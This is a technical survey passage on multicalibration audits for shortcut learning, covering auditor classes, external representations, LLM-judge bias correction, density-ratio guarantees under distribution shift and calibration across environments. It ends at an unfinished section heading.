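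This guarantee assumes that each round finds a function whose correlation with the residuals is at least a fraction κ of the best available in the larger class. When the algorithm stops at a threshold α, the remaining gap on a group of mass m is at most 2α/(κ√m). For the disagreement group, with m = 0.05 and α = 0.01, this limit is 0.09 if the search is perfect (κ = 1). If κ is 0.1, the limit is 0.89, and the 50-point error could remain. A tree algorithm may have a κ near zero on this problem if the first split alone brings no benefit.

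In Ye and Li's simulations, auditors that had no list of groups and only shifted the average output in each band barely reduced group bias. Linear and tree-based auditors reduced it much more because they could use the other features. Stopping early was also important, since long runs began to fit noise.

### The cost of declaring a model safe

Finding one witness proves that a model has failed. Showing that no witness exists is harder, and Okoroafor proves that it can be harder than training a multicalibrated model.

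The difficulty comes from the sum over output levels in the definition of multicalibration. The same auditor is used at every level, but its correlation with the residuals may be positive at some levels and negative at others. Finding the worst auditor by running a learning algorithm for every combination of signs takes about a million runs with 20 output levels. Fewer than 80 runs are enough for an estimate within a factor of √20, or about 4.5, plus a small additive error. Okoroafor shows that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close in general, even for classes in which finding the best single auditor is fast. An algorithm that learns a multicalibrated model avoids this problem because its guarantee comes from how it builds the model, so it never has to measure the error of an arbitrary one.

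Swap multicalibration is stricter than ordinary multicalibration, so a small swap error implies a small ordinary error. It is also easier to check, because it allows a different auditor at each output level. The levels can therefore be searched separately, and 20 levels need only 40 runs. Swap multicalibration also suits shortcut failures, because the witness is "landbird" at high outputs and "waterbird" at low outputs.

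The data requirements are still large. For the ordinary error, Okoroafor's upper bound on the number of labels grows as (d + m)/ε², where m is now the number of output levels, ε is the precision of the estimate and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the auditor class is. For linear auditors on 2,048 coordinates, d is 2,049. With 20 levels and a precision of 0.01, the bound is about 20 million labels before constants and logarithmic factors. It covers the worst possible distribution, so a particular audit may need far fewer. By comparison, 100 labels could be enough to confirm c as a witness.

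Some measures of error cannot be audited with any amount of data. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues study one such measure, the distance a model's predictions would have to move to become perfectly multicalibrated. They construct a case in which an arbitrarily small change in the true probability of one input makes this distance jump from 0 to at least 0.3. No finite sample can rule out such a change, so the distance cannot be reliably estimated, although a smoothed version of it can.

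Derhake and colleagues also argue that a measure must give less weight to smaller groups. Otherwise a group too rare to appear in the sample could determine the result.

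## Can auditors with outside information find the group?

An auditor that finds no witness in the representation can look for one elsewhere. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish internal from external representations. A model computes an internal representation on the way to its output. An auditor with enough computing power could recompute it from the input, so access to it saves computation but adds no information. An external representation comes from another model, a separate set of records or a human expert, and it may contain information that no computation could extract from the input.

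Another model's embedding of the same photograph counts as external, but it is still a function of the photograph. With it, an auditor may not have to learn what birds look like, but an embedding cannot add information that its input lacks. For example, an embedding of a loan file cannot supply an income that the file omits. The table applies this reasoning to each place where the causal feature can be missing.

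| Source of information | Can it help if the input lacks the causal feature? | Can it help if the representation lacks the feature or the head underweights it? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input, with a stronger auditor | No | Yes, if the auditor can learn to recognise the feature |
| Another model's representation of the input | No | Yes, if that model encodes the feature |
| Proxy computed from the input | No | Yes, if someone had examples with the feature recorded |
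| Attribute recorded separately | Yes, if it tracks the feature | Yes, if it tracks the feature |
| A second model's predictions | Only if that model has other inputs | Yes, if that model uses the feature |
| Human expert | Yes, if the expert can observe the feature | Yes, if the expert uses it |

The raw input is always available, but an auditor that starts from pixels has to learn most of the original task from the few examples where the shortcut fails. Pretrained representations are attractive because they already encode much of what the auditor would otherwise have to learn.

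### Another model's representation of the same input

Kim and colleagues compared internal and external representations for auditing a network that classified faces as male or female. The network was 98.4% accurate on CelebA, the source of its training data. On a smaller set of faces with a better balance of skin tones, it misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women and at most 1% of men. The auditor, a ridge regression, received no information about race or gender. Its input was the network's last layer, the layer before that, or the encoding from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

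| Representation used for the correction | Error, all faces | Error, dark-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.9% | 39.8% |
| Autoencoder | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Network's last layer | 4.3% | 13.6% |
| Network's second-to-last layer | 5.1% | 17.0% |

The autoencoder did best, but by a small margin. The test set had 415 people, about 88 of them dark-skinned women, so the difference between 12.5% and 13.6% is one person. Kim and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder preserves details such as skin tone because it has to reconstruct the whole image, while the classifier may drop details that didn't help on its unbalanced training data.

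A test on 6,880 other faces gave a similar ranking. The error for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3% with the autoencoder and to 13.6% with the last layer. The error for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2% with the autoencoder and to 2.6% with the last layer, so part of the gain for women came from a general shift toward predicting "female". In both tests, the network's own layers contained most of the information the auditor needed. This fits the last-layer experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which networks encoded the causal feature but gave it too little weight.

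The audit also gave some evidence of a shortcut. In the first round, the three test photographs with the highest auditor scores all showed women, while those with scores near zero showed men in suits. Kim and colleagues infer that the network may have treated a suit as strong evidence of a man. In the second round, after one correction, the photographs with the highest scores showed dark-skinned women.

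### Finding the group when the labels are known

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) search for failing groups in the embeddings of CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared space. For each class, they fit a linear classifier that separates the held-out images the model got right from those it got wrong. They avoid the model's own representation because the model may have memorised the few exceptions in its training data and could then represent them quite differently from similar new images.

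Their main test used a model that classified faces as old or young. In its training data, most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the linear classifiers flagged as errors. Because CLIP places captions in the same space as images, the method can also describe a failing group in words. *Domino* (2022) had already searched CLIP's space with a mixture model, which sorts images into clusters. In a comparison by Jain and colleagues, the linear classifiers picked out the minority gender more reliably than *Domino* did.

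The results were weaker for a shortcut that was already in the data. Some chest X-rays are front-to-back images, which technicians can take when a patient is too ill to stand. Among X-rays without fluid around the lungs, front-to-back images made up 38% of the total, 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images flagged by the linear classifier. The classifier flagged 28% of the X-rays, although the model was wrong on only 13%.

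Knowing the label makes this search much easier than an audit of new inputs. Among photographs labelled "landbird", a background model fails on those over water, so the background alone identifies the failures. The method of Jain and colleagues could therefore find the shortcut-failure group S among labelled images even if CLIP encoded only backgrounds. Without labels, an auditor has only the model's output to start from. Among photographs with output 0.95, the failures are the landbirds, and finding them requires the causal feature.

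That is plausible, because Fazla and Hashemi found pairs of photographs that CLIP matched by background rather than by bird. CLIP might therefore be less useful to an auditor of unlabelled photographs than the 89% suggests.

The method can show a developer with labelled data which shortcut to look for, and the developer can then collect or generate examples to balance the dataset. Jain and colleagues generated 100 images per class from the captions of failing groups, such as white cats on grass, and retrained the last layer on the enlarged dataset. This improved accuracy on those groups more than adding generic generated images did.

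*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses the labels less directly. It blurs each training photograph and checks whether the network's predicted class changes. The idea is that a fully trained network classifies most photographs by a shared rule that still works after blurring, but fits the exceptions using details of individual images that blurring removes. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70% of the mismatched photographs and 6% of the others. Of the 462 photographs whose predictions changed, 169 were mismatched.

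Kumar then retrained the network, sampling the flagged and unflagged photographs of each class equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when sampling was based on the true group labels. The method needs no group labels, even for tuning. The evidence is a single run on one dataset, with one blur setting.

This signal exists because the network has memorised the labels of the exceptions, so it applies to labelled training data. The network hasn't memorised a new image of a landbird on water, so if it relies on the background, it will probably make the same wrong prediction before and after blurring. Memorised labelling errors could also trigger the flag, and sampling those more often would do harm.

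*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels and the model's own representation. It averages the representation within each class and flags the examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. A version of the two-feature example shows why this works. Suppose the representation is (Ba, c), where B is the strength of the shortcut relative to the causal feature. With 95% agreement, the average waterbird is at (0.9B, 1) and the average landbird is at (−0.9B, −1). A landbird on water is at (B, −1). Its squared distance is 3.61B² from the landbird average and 0.01B² + 4 from the waterbird average, so it is closer to the waterbird average, and is flagged, if B exceeds about 1.05.

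A shortcut only 5% stronger than the causal feature is therefore enough to separate the groups perfectly in this noise-free example. The separation requires the label, because the nearest average alone reveals only the background. Li and colleagues use the groups they find to remove the shortcut from the representation and retrain the classifier. They report that worst-group accuracy improves by an average of about 20% over ordinary training.

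### Correcting a language model that acts as a judge

The experiments in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* are closer to a real audit because the corrected model has to work on new cases without labels. The judge is Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight language model from Meta. It reads a question and two answers, then states its confidence that a person would prefer the first answer. The boosted-tree algorithm of Tax and colleagues corrects this confidence. Its inputs are the confidence and a compressed version of the difference between the two answers' embeddings, taken from the judge's last hidden layer.

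The researchers used five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons each. They examined the judge's bias toward answers in a particular position, toward longer answers, and toward answers from its own model family. To measure the error on a group, they sorted its comparisons by confidence, added up the residuals in that order, and divided the range of the running total by the group's size. The correction had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and bias, compared with the raw judge and four methods designed for particular biases. The three exceptions were on the two smallest datasets.

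The table shows the errors on PKU, the largest dataset. Temperature scaling is a standard calibration method that makes all confidences more or less extreme by a common factor. It uses labelled data but no representation.

| Correction | Position error | Length error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 22.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.6% | 19.8% |
| Trees with the judge's hidden states | 2.8% | 5.6% |
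| Trees with a separate embedding model | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| Trees with the judge's hidden states and named groups | 2.6% | 2.8% |

For length, most of the error reduction came from the representation. Temperature scaling reduced the error by 2.6 percentage points, while the trees with hidden states reduced it by 16.9. Adding an input that showed which answer was longer then halved the remaining error, although the trees could already predict this from the hidden states with 92% accuracy.

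For position, temperature scaling alone achieved 6.8 of the 9.6 points of improvement. Position on PKU is the paper's example of a protected group that the trees could recover no better than chance.

A simpler explanation may be that the position groups in PKU are random. To define position groups, the researchers put the two answers in alphabetical order of their source models' names and recorded which one the judge read first. Both answers in a PKU pair come from the same model, so this order may be arbitrary. If it is, each group is effectively a random half of the data, so nobody could recover its membership, and its calibration error would be about the same as the whole dataset's.

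For the raw judge and all four rival methods, the position errors on PKU also match, to two decimal places, the errors for 1,000 automatically generated groups. This supports the same reading, because the match would make sense if both reflected miscalibration across the whole dataset. The theorem that an unrecoverable group can still be safe does not depend on this experiment, but PKU is only weak evidence that such groups occur in practice.

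ArenaExpl, a dataset of users' votes on chatbot answers, gives a better test of position bias. Its answers come from many models, and the trees could recover the position groups with 76% accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced the error from 16.1% to 6.6%, using the hidden states reduced it to 3.7%, and naming the groups reduced it to 2.5%.

The separate embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, did about as well as the judge's hidden states on position and family bias but worse on length bias in all five datasets. The researchers suggest that the judge's hidden states encode length directly. Kim and colleagues found a small advantage for the outside representation, but their network had learned only one narrow task, while a language model's hidden states serve many tasks. The embedding model is also about one-fiftieth the size of the judge, so the comparison reflects differences in size as well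 as source. Naming the groups removed the disadvantage on PKU, where the length error with the separate embeddings fell from 7.4% to 2.4%.

None of the named groups is a shortcut-failure group. The group "the first answer is longer" is defined by the value of the shortcut feature, but the shortcut fails on comparisons in which the longer answer is worse. A judge that relied entirely on length could be perfectly calibrated on both length groups, just as the background model is calibrated on both water and land scenes.

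Accuracy is more informative here. On PKU, it rose from 63% to 69% with the hidden states, but only to 64% with temperature scaling. The hidden states must have held information, not reflected in the judge's stated confidence, about which answer was better. The separate embeddings also brought accuracy to 69%, so an auditor without access to the judge's internals could have made the same improvement.

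### Proxies and separate records

Bharti and colleagues tested their proxy certificates on data from which they had removed attributes such as race or sex. In their set-up, the proxy developer needs an error rate for each proxy and examples that pair the input features with the true attributes. These examples don't need labels for the prediction task.

The table shows the certified limit on the multicalibration violation before and after correction on the proxy groups. The first two rows use Californian census data, and all three models are decision trees.

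| Task | Limit before | Limit after | Largest proxy error listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict income above $50,000 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.122 (white women) |
| Predict public health insurance | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.079 (women) |
| Detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.092 (white patients) |

After the correction, most of each limit appears to come from the proxies' own errors. Adjusting the model can reduce the violation on the proxy groups but can't make the proxies more accurate, so better proxies would help more than further correction.

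The drop on X-rays is also due in large part to a poor starting model. That model, a decision tree, used features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. A network trained directly on the X-rays had a certified limit of about 0.12 before any correction, and a linear model had 0.11. Correction made almost no difference to either.

The empty-proxy problem can arise here too. In the income data, the proxy for Black women was wrong for 2.7% of people. If Black women made up 3% of the data, a proxy that included nobody would be wrong for 3%, which is only slightly worse.

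To build a proxy for S, a developer would also need examples that record both the shortcut and the causal feature. In the bird photographs, recording the causal feature amounts to recording the label. In the loan example, a proxy computed from the file could not supply the missing income.

Separately recorded attributes don't have this limitation. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere but also has doctors' observations and patients' histories. The model may be multicalibrated for very complex functions of the X-ray and still fail a test based on a simple function of those records.

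Whether outside records help depends on which attribute they contain. Labelling every photograph's background would add nothing to an audit of the background model, because that model is already calibrated on each background. Those labels would help only if the auditor also had some information about the bird.

### Where two models disagree

Disagreement between two models can reveal a group that neither developer named. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) shows that if two models disagree substantially on many inputs, the region where they disagree can be used to improve at least one of them.

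The argument uses the correction step of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. Suppose one model's output is at least ε higher than the other's throughout a region of mass m. The region has only one average label, so at least one model's average output there is off by at least ε/2. Shifting that model's outputs by its average error reduces its squared error by at least mε²/4. The corrections must therefore eventually end, and the two resulting models rarely disagree by much.

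If the second model recognises birds perfectly, it disagrees with the background model on exactly the members of S. The background model's output is higher than the second model's for landbirds on water and lower for waterbirds on land. The direction of the disagreement separates the two halves of S, so the auditor never has to express an exclusive-or.

An imperfect second model gives a less clear result. On water scenes, the head retrained on balanced data in the previous section disagrees with the background model about the label whenever the head's signal indicates a landbird. For these photographs, the background model outputs 0.95 and the retrained head outputs 0.1, while the actual share of waterbirds is 0.68.

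Both models are wrong about this group, and the retrained head is further off. Correcting both brings them to 0.68, so they agree but misclassify every landbird in the group. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that either is right on S. Two networks that rely on the background in the same way would agree from the start, so there would be no disagreement to investigate.

The paper limits its claim in a similar way. It shows that two parties who agree on the data distribution, and who have enough data to settle their disagreements, cannot continue to disagree substantially on many cases. It does not offer a method for finding each individual's correct probability.

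### Experts who observe something else

A human expert can supply a causal feature that is missing from the input. For example, a loan officer who has interviewed an applicant may know their income when the file omits it. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use such judgments in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* to separate inputs that an algorithm cannot distinguish. They found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgment can improve predictions on particular cases, and that these cases can be identified in advance.

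*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* develops the same idea with physicians. The simplest version compares patients whose recorded features are identical. If a physician's judgment predicts which of them will have the outcome, the judgment contains information that the features do not. Exact matches can be scarce, so this 2024 paper groups inputs that no predictor in a chosen class can distinguish, then uses human judgment to distinguish them. In the two-feature example, all photographs with a water background form such a group for predictors that use only the representation.

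An expert can be useful without being more accurate than the model, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) also points out. Suppose an expert identifies birds correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the background, while the background model is 95% accurate. If an auditor had the expert's opinion and the true label for 500 water scenes, the average product of the model's residual and the centred opinion would be about five standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence of a calibration violation.

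Correcting the model with the expert's opinion changes its prediction only if the expert is more reliable than the background. The same limit applies to using a noisy signal in the representation.

The corrected model also needs the expert's opinion on new cases, at least those where it is likely to matter. The opinion helps only if it reflects the causal feature. A radiologist who relies on the chest drain to diagnose a collapsed lung will tend to make the same mistakes as a network that does.

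## What happens to the guarantee when the shortcut stops working after the audit?

A multicalibration guarantee holds on average over the audit distribution, so it limits errors on new data only as far as the new data resemble the audit data. Shortcuts often fail because the new data differ. A bird classifier that relies on water in the background to recognize ducks might pass an audit on photographs from nature reserves and then fail on photographs from city parks, where ducks stand on lawns.

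### When the failure group is empty

Suppose the shortcut feature a (the background) and the causal feature c (the bird) agree on every input in the audit distribution. The shortcut-failure group S then has no members in that distribution. A model that outputs 1 for every water background and 0 for every land background has a residual of zero on every photograph, so it passes every auditor at any tolerance. A model that uses only the bird produces the same outputs, so neither more data from this distribution nor a richer auditor class can distinguish the two. Networks trained on data where the features always agree often still encode the bird, so an auditor may be able to express S, but it has no labelled members of S to test.

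A sample can lack exceptions even if the population has some. If the features disagree in one photograph in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 photographs will include none from S 37% of the time. If a sample of n photographs has no exceptions, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that exceptions make up less than about 3/n of the population. For a sample of 4,795 photographs, the size of the Waterbirds training set, this limit is about 0.06%.

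An empty group also makes it hard to tell what changed later. Statisticians distinguish a change in the mix of inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of the second kind of change is ill-defined when the two populations don't contain the same inputs. If the old data include no landbirds on water, there is no old label rate to compare with the new one.

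### Density ratios as auditors

If S has members at the time of the audit, the audit can protect against growth in their number. The key result is from *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022), which considers a researcher who has labelled data from one population, the source, and wants to know the average outcome in another, the target. The standard method weights each labelled case by the density ratio w(x), which is the frequency of the input x in the target divided by its frequency in the source. Estimating w requires unlabelled data from the target and must be repeated for each new target.

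A suitably audited model can replace this reweighting. If the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both populations, then

E_target[y − p(x)] = E_source[w(x) · (y − p(x))].

The right side is the multiaccuracy test with w as the auditor. If the auditor class contains w, the model's average bias in the target is at most α. This bound holds for every target whose ratio is in the class, so nobody has to know the target in advance. Kim, Kern and colleagues call this universal adaptability. If the class contains only an approximation to w, the bound loosens by the average gap between w and the approximation. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the idea from estimating averages to making predictions and quantifying their uncertainty.

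Kim, Kern and colleagues tested the method on two US health surveys by estimating the share of participants who died within 15 years. The rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target. A random forest trained on the source overestimated the target rate by 1.1 percentage points. Correcting the forest with ridge-regression auditors, using only source data, reduced the error to 0.5 points. Standard reweighting had an error of 2.4 points. For people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%, the correction reduced the error from 6.0 points to 1.8.

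In a second experiment, on voting surveys, the researchers exaggerated the differences between populations in several ways. Decision-tree auditors kept the error low when a decision tree had generated the shift, but left considerable error when a logistic model had. The auditor class therefore has to suit the shift that happens.

### What the ratio looks like for a shortcut

In the two-feature example, suppose agreement between background and bird drops from 95% to 50%.

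| Background and bird | Share before | Share after | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, waterbird | 47.5% | 25% | 0.53 |
| Land, landbird | 47.5% | 25% | 0.53 |
| Water, landbird | 2.5% | 25% | 10 |
| Land, waterbird | 2.5% | 25% | 10 |

The ratio equals 0.53 plus 9.47 times the indicator of S. Most auditor classes already contain constants, so only the indicator of S needs to be added, which is the exclusive-or that linear auditors can't express.

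The tolerance also grows. Auditors take values between −1 and 1, so the class can contain w/10 but not w, and the bound on the target's bias becomes 10α. Ye and Li's general rule is that a non-negative auditor h protects against the shift that reweights inputs in proportion to h, with a tolerance of α/E[h]. Here E[w/10] is 0.1. A more reliable shortcut makes the guarantee weaker, because the factor grows without limit as the original share of S approaches zero. For example, if disagreement rises from 1% to 50%, the tolerance grows 50-fold, and an audit with α = 0.02 then guarantees nothing.

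Even when this bound holds, it covers only the average prediction. In the new population, the errors in the two halves of S still cancel, so the shortcut model's average output is 0.5, which equals the share of waterbirds. But only half of the photographs with output 0.95 show waterbirds. The model would still give an accurate count of waterbirds, but half of its individual predictions would be wrong.

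Kim, Kern and colleagues use "multicalibration" to mean multiaccuracy, and note that true multicalibration, which is stricter, gives a stronger guarantee. Testing w/10 separately at each output level gives violations of 0.0225 at both 0.95 and 0.05, which sum to 0.045. An audit with both features and a tolerance below 0.045 would therefore flag the shortcut model before the shift. If the correction then brings the output to the true label, the model stays correct at any level of agreement.

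Wu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for accuracy. If the auditor class is rich enough and only the mix of inputs changes, a sufficiently multicalibrated model is close to the best possible predictor in every target population. But with ten output levels, keeping the mean squared error within 0.03 of the optimum requires a squared violation below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, a condition no real audit could meet.

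### One event, two auditors

All of these results assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Whether it does depends on which features the auditor sees. If the auditor sees both the bird and the background, the drop in agreement between them changes only the mix of inputs, because waterbirds still have label 1 and landbirds label 0. If it sees only the background, the mix of inputs stays the same but their relation to the labels changes, because water scenes now contain waterbirds 50% of the time instead of 95%.

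Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a bound that makes this difference precise. It applies to a classifier h and a class of candidate rules, and it has two terms:

- **Shift multiaccuracy error.** Take each rule's rate of disagreement with h on the new inputs and subtract the rule's error rate on the old labelled data. The largest result is the shift multiaccuracy error, and computing it takes no new labels.
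- **Joint error.** This is the lowest total error, on old and new data together, that a single rule in the class achieves. Without new labels, it generally can't be estimated.

The error rate of h on the new data is at most the rate at which h disagrees with a rule f plus the error rate of f, because h can be wrong on an input only if it disagrees with f or f is itself wrong. The next table applies this bound to the classifier that predicts "waterbird" for every water background. The class contains every rule based on the features available to the auditor.

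| | Auditor sees only the background | Auditor sees background and bird |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | Unchanged | Disagreement rises from 5% to 50% |
| Relation between input and label | Changed | Unchanged |
| Shift multiaccuracy error | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Joint error | 0.55 | 0 |
| Bound on the new error | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The true error is 0.50 in both columns. With both features, all of it is in the term that can be estimated without new labels. Among 200 new photographs, about 100 would have mismatched backgrounds instead of the expected 10, so the auditor would notice the change. With only the background, nearly all of the bound comes from the term that can't be estimated without new labels, because new photographs would look the same as the old ones, however many the auditor collected.

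### Auditors that use the label

An auditor whose only input feature is the background can still describe the shift if the density ratio it uses also depends on the label. This ratio, w(a, y), is 10 when the background and label disagree and 0.53 when they agree. Ordinary audits exclude auditors that use the label because even a model that outputs the exact probabilities can fail their tests.

Wu and colleagues test the model only with density ratios between the audit distribution and the populations where it might be used later. A model that passes every such test is calibrated in each of these populations, so 90% of the cases with an output of 0.9 have a positive label in every one. If the squared violation is at most α, remapping the outputs could lower the model's mean squared error by at most 2√α in any of these populations.

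They also prove that this kind of multicalibration is equivalent to invariance, a central idea in research on changing data. A representation is invariant if the same rule for turning it into predictions is optimal in every environment, meaning every population the data might come from. An earlier method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), searches for invariant representations in the hope that they capture causes.

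In the two-feature example, suppose the background agrees with the label in 95% of photographs in one environment and 50% in the other, and the model uses only the background. The label rate for water scenes is then 0.95 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, so the model can be calibrated in both only if it outputs 0.5 for every photograph, whether the scene is water or land. This model is useless as a classifier, but its confidence is no higher than the background can support in both environments.

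The best predictor on the original data may fail the audit, so requiring a predictor to pass can reduce accuracy on that data. Wu and colleagues give an example with numerical outcomes. A cause x₁ produces the outcome y = x₁ + ε₁, and the outcome produces a second feature x₂ = y + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent noise. If both have variance 1, the best predictor is the average of x₁ and x₂, with a mean squared error of 0.5. It fails the audit for the auditor y − x₂, with a violation of 0.5. Predicting x₁ alone passes, but its error is 1. However, x₁ alone does better if x₂ becomes much less reliable. When the variance of ε₂ rises to 9, the error of the average rises to 2.5, while the error of x₁ alone stays at 1.

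The same trade-off appears in the earlier case of a 90% reliable signal of the bird. After the shift, the accuracy of the predictor that was best on the original data falls from 95% to 50%, while the invariant model, which uses only the signal, stays at 90%. The invariant model is the better choice only if agreement is likely to fall below 90%, and the audit data contain no information about whether it will.

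Wu and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. The more features a predictor uses, the fewer kinds of change it is protected against. For example, a predictor that ignores every feature and always outputs the overall label rate stays calibrated under any change that doesn't alter that rate.

New inputs have no labels, so the correction algorithm works in two steps at each output level. It fits the labels using the label-dependent auditors, then trains an ordinary model to predict the fitted values from the inputs alone. It repeats these steps, and the mean squared error on the original data can rise during this process. The convergence proof covers only normally distributed data.

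In tests on income data divided by occupation, the algorithm reduced the root-mean-square error on new occupations from 0.487 to 0.428, while the best rival method reached 0.455. A model trained on the target data reached 0.332, and the algorithm left much of the gap to that model open. On satellite images used to estimate poverty, the main score rose only from 0.48 to 0.50, with a standard error of 0.06.

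### Calibration in several environments

Estimating label-dependent ratios is easiest when the audit data come from several known environments. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking a model's calibration in each environment. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 90% chance of being ill, but 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The features behind the prediction are related to illness differently in the two hospitals, which suggests that the classifier relies on a shortcut. Wald and colleagues prove that calibration in every environment implies invariance, and that any invariant classifier can be calibrated in every environment by a single remapping of its outputs.

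This test can expose a shortcut without access to the causal feature, because the auditor needs only the model's output, the label and the name of the region. Suppose half of the bird photographs come from a region with 95% agreement and half from a region with 80%. A background model trained on both regions outputs 0.875 for water scenes, which is correct on average, but the label rate is 0.95 in one region and 0.80 in the other. With 100 labelled water scenes from each region, this difference is more than three standard errors.

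For a single shortcut like this one, two environments are enough in principle. At each output level, the average residual changes linearly with the rate of agreement, so the signed violation at 50% agreement is three times the signed violation at 80% minus twice the signed violation at 95%. If the total violation in each environment is at most α, the total at 50% is at most 5α. The guarantee is much weaker when the two environments have similar agreement rates. With rates of 95% and 94%, the same calculation gives a bound of 89α.

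Real data may contain many shortcut features. Wald and colleagues analyse linear classifiers on normally distributed features. They prove that a classifier calibrated in every environment must ignore all the shortcut features if there are more than twice as many environments as shortcut features and the environments differ from each other in a sufficiently general way. If half of the 2,048 coordinates of a ResNet-50 representation carried shortcut information, the theorem would require more than 2,048 environments. It also assumes unlimited data. Wald and colleagues regard this theory as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification.

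They tested three methods on models trained in the standard way. Pooled calibration fits one isotonic regression curve to the data from all environments. Worst-case calibration chooses the curve that minimises the error in the worst environment. Their own method, CLOvE, retrains the network's top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment.

| Task and measure | No correction | Pooled | Worst-case | CLOvE |
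|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Land use, worst new region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Toxic comments, group accuracy | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

Pooled calibration uses no information about environments, yet it accounts for half of CLOvE's gain on tumours and most of its gain on comments. With two classes, a rising calibration curve can change accuracy only by moving the threshold between them, so that part of the gain doesn't come from removing a shortcut. The land-use results are better evidence for calibrating across environments, because pooled calibration barely helped there. The tumour results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points before correction.

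Calibration may be more useful for choosing between models. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on Colored MNIST, a set of digit images in which the correlation between color and label reverses from training to test data. The average calibration error across training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the penalty used in the practical version of IRM.

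### Where the environments would come from

All of these methods need populations that differ in how reliable the shortcut is. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) describe the resulting circularity, in which recognising a shortcut requires suitable environments, but choosing them requires knowledge of the shortcut.

An auditor that can recover both features avoids this circularity. If the class contains an indicator for each of the four combinations of background and bird, it covers any change in their proportions, and nobody has to know which feature is the shortcut. The audit data still need enough examples of each combination. The circularity matters most when the representation lacks the bird feature or when S is empty.

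Audit data often come with a hospital, region, camera or date, and an auditor can also test calibration on each without a theory of what might go wrong. This exposes a shortcut only if its reliability varies by at least one of these. If every hospital inserts chest drains before taking X-rays, comparing hospitals won't reveal that a model relies on the drain. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text, avoids this problem by varying the strength of known shortcuts between training sets. That is a sound way to evaluate a method, but an auditor who doesn't know the shortcut can't use it.

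When the data have no such records, Wu and colleagues build an auditor from a first model's squared errors, assuming that members of a neglected group tend to have large errors. In the two-feature example, the shortcut model's squared error is 0.9025 on S and 0.0025 elsewhere, so a weighted sum of the squared error and a constant reproduces the density ratio exactly. Label noise breaks this match. If annotators flip one label in ten, about two-thirds of the photographs with large errors are mislabelled pictures in which the bird and the background agree. On a dataset of ships' power consumption, the method had an error of 1.61, compared with 1.92 for standard training and 1.69 for the best rivals, but the standard errors were about 0.2. When S is empty, it contains no photographs with large errors, so this approach also fails.

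Matymov and colleagues create new environments by transforming the training data, for example by rotating images or changing how closely a digit's color follows its label. Their method learns which transformations to apply while it trains the model. Its guarantee extends to other mixtures of transformations, with an extra error of up to √(ρ/2), where ρ measures how far the new mixture is from the learned one. If the new population involves a transformation that the method never applies, ρ is infinite and the guarantee doesn't limit the error. Someone still has to choose the set of possible transformations, and rotations, for example, don't cover a change of background from a lake to a lawn.

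## What does this imply for confident errors and for asking for help?

A multicalibrated model can be confident and wrong even when new data resemble the audit data. Multicalibration limits how often this happens in each confidence band, but it doesn't determine which inputs the errors fall on. This is a problem for any system that acts alone when it is confident and asks a person for help when it is not.

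### What 95% confidence guarantees

If the auditor class includes the whole population, the actual error rate in a confidence band is within α/m of the stated rate, where m is the share of the population in that band. In the two-feature example, each band holds half the population, so with α = 0.01, predictions made with 95% confidence are wrong between 3% and 7% of the time.

For a group in the class, m is the mass of the group that falls inside the band. If the group makes up a tenth of the band, m is 0.05 and the margin grows to 20 percentage points. Under the noise-scaled tolerance in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, α = 0.01 keeps the band's overall error rate within half a point of 5%.

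Very confident predictions need a much stricter tolerance. Suppose a model outputs 0.999 for a tenth of the population. With α = 0.01 under the usual definition, the output can be off by 10 percentage points, so the actual error rate could be about 10% instead of the 0.1% implied by the output.

For a group outside the class, the only limit on the error rate comes from the total number of errors in the band. If 5% of the band's predictions are wrong, a group that makes up half the band can have an error rate of at most 10%, and a group that makes up a fifth can have at most 25%. In a group that makes up a twentieth, every prediction can be wrong. This happens in the shortcut-failure group S, which makes up 5% of the band and contains all of the band's errors.

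### When a loss predictor can beat the model's own estimate

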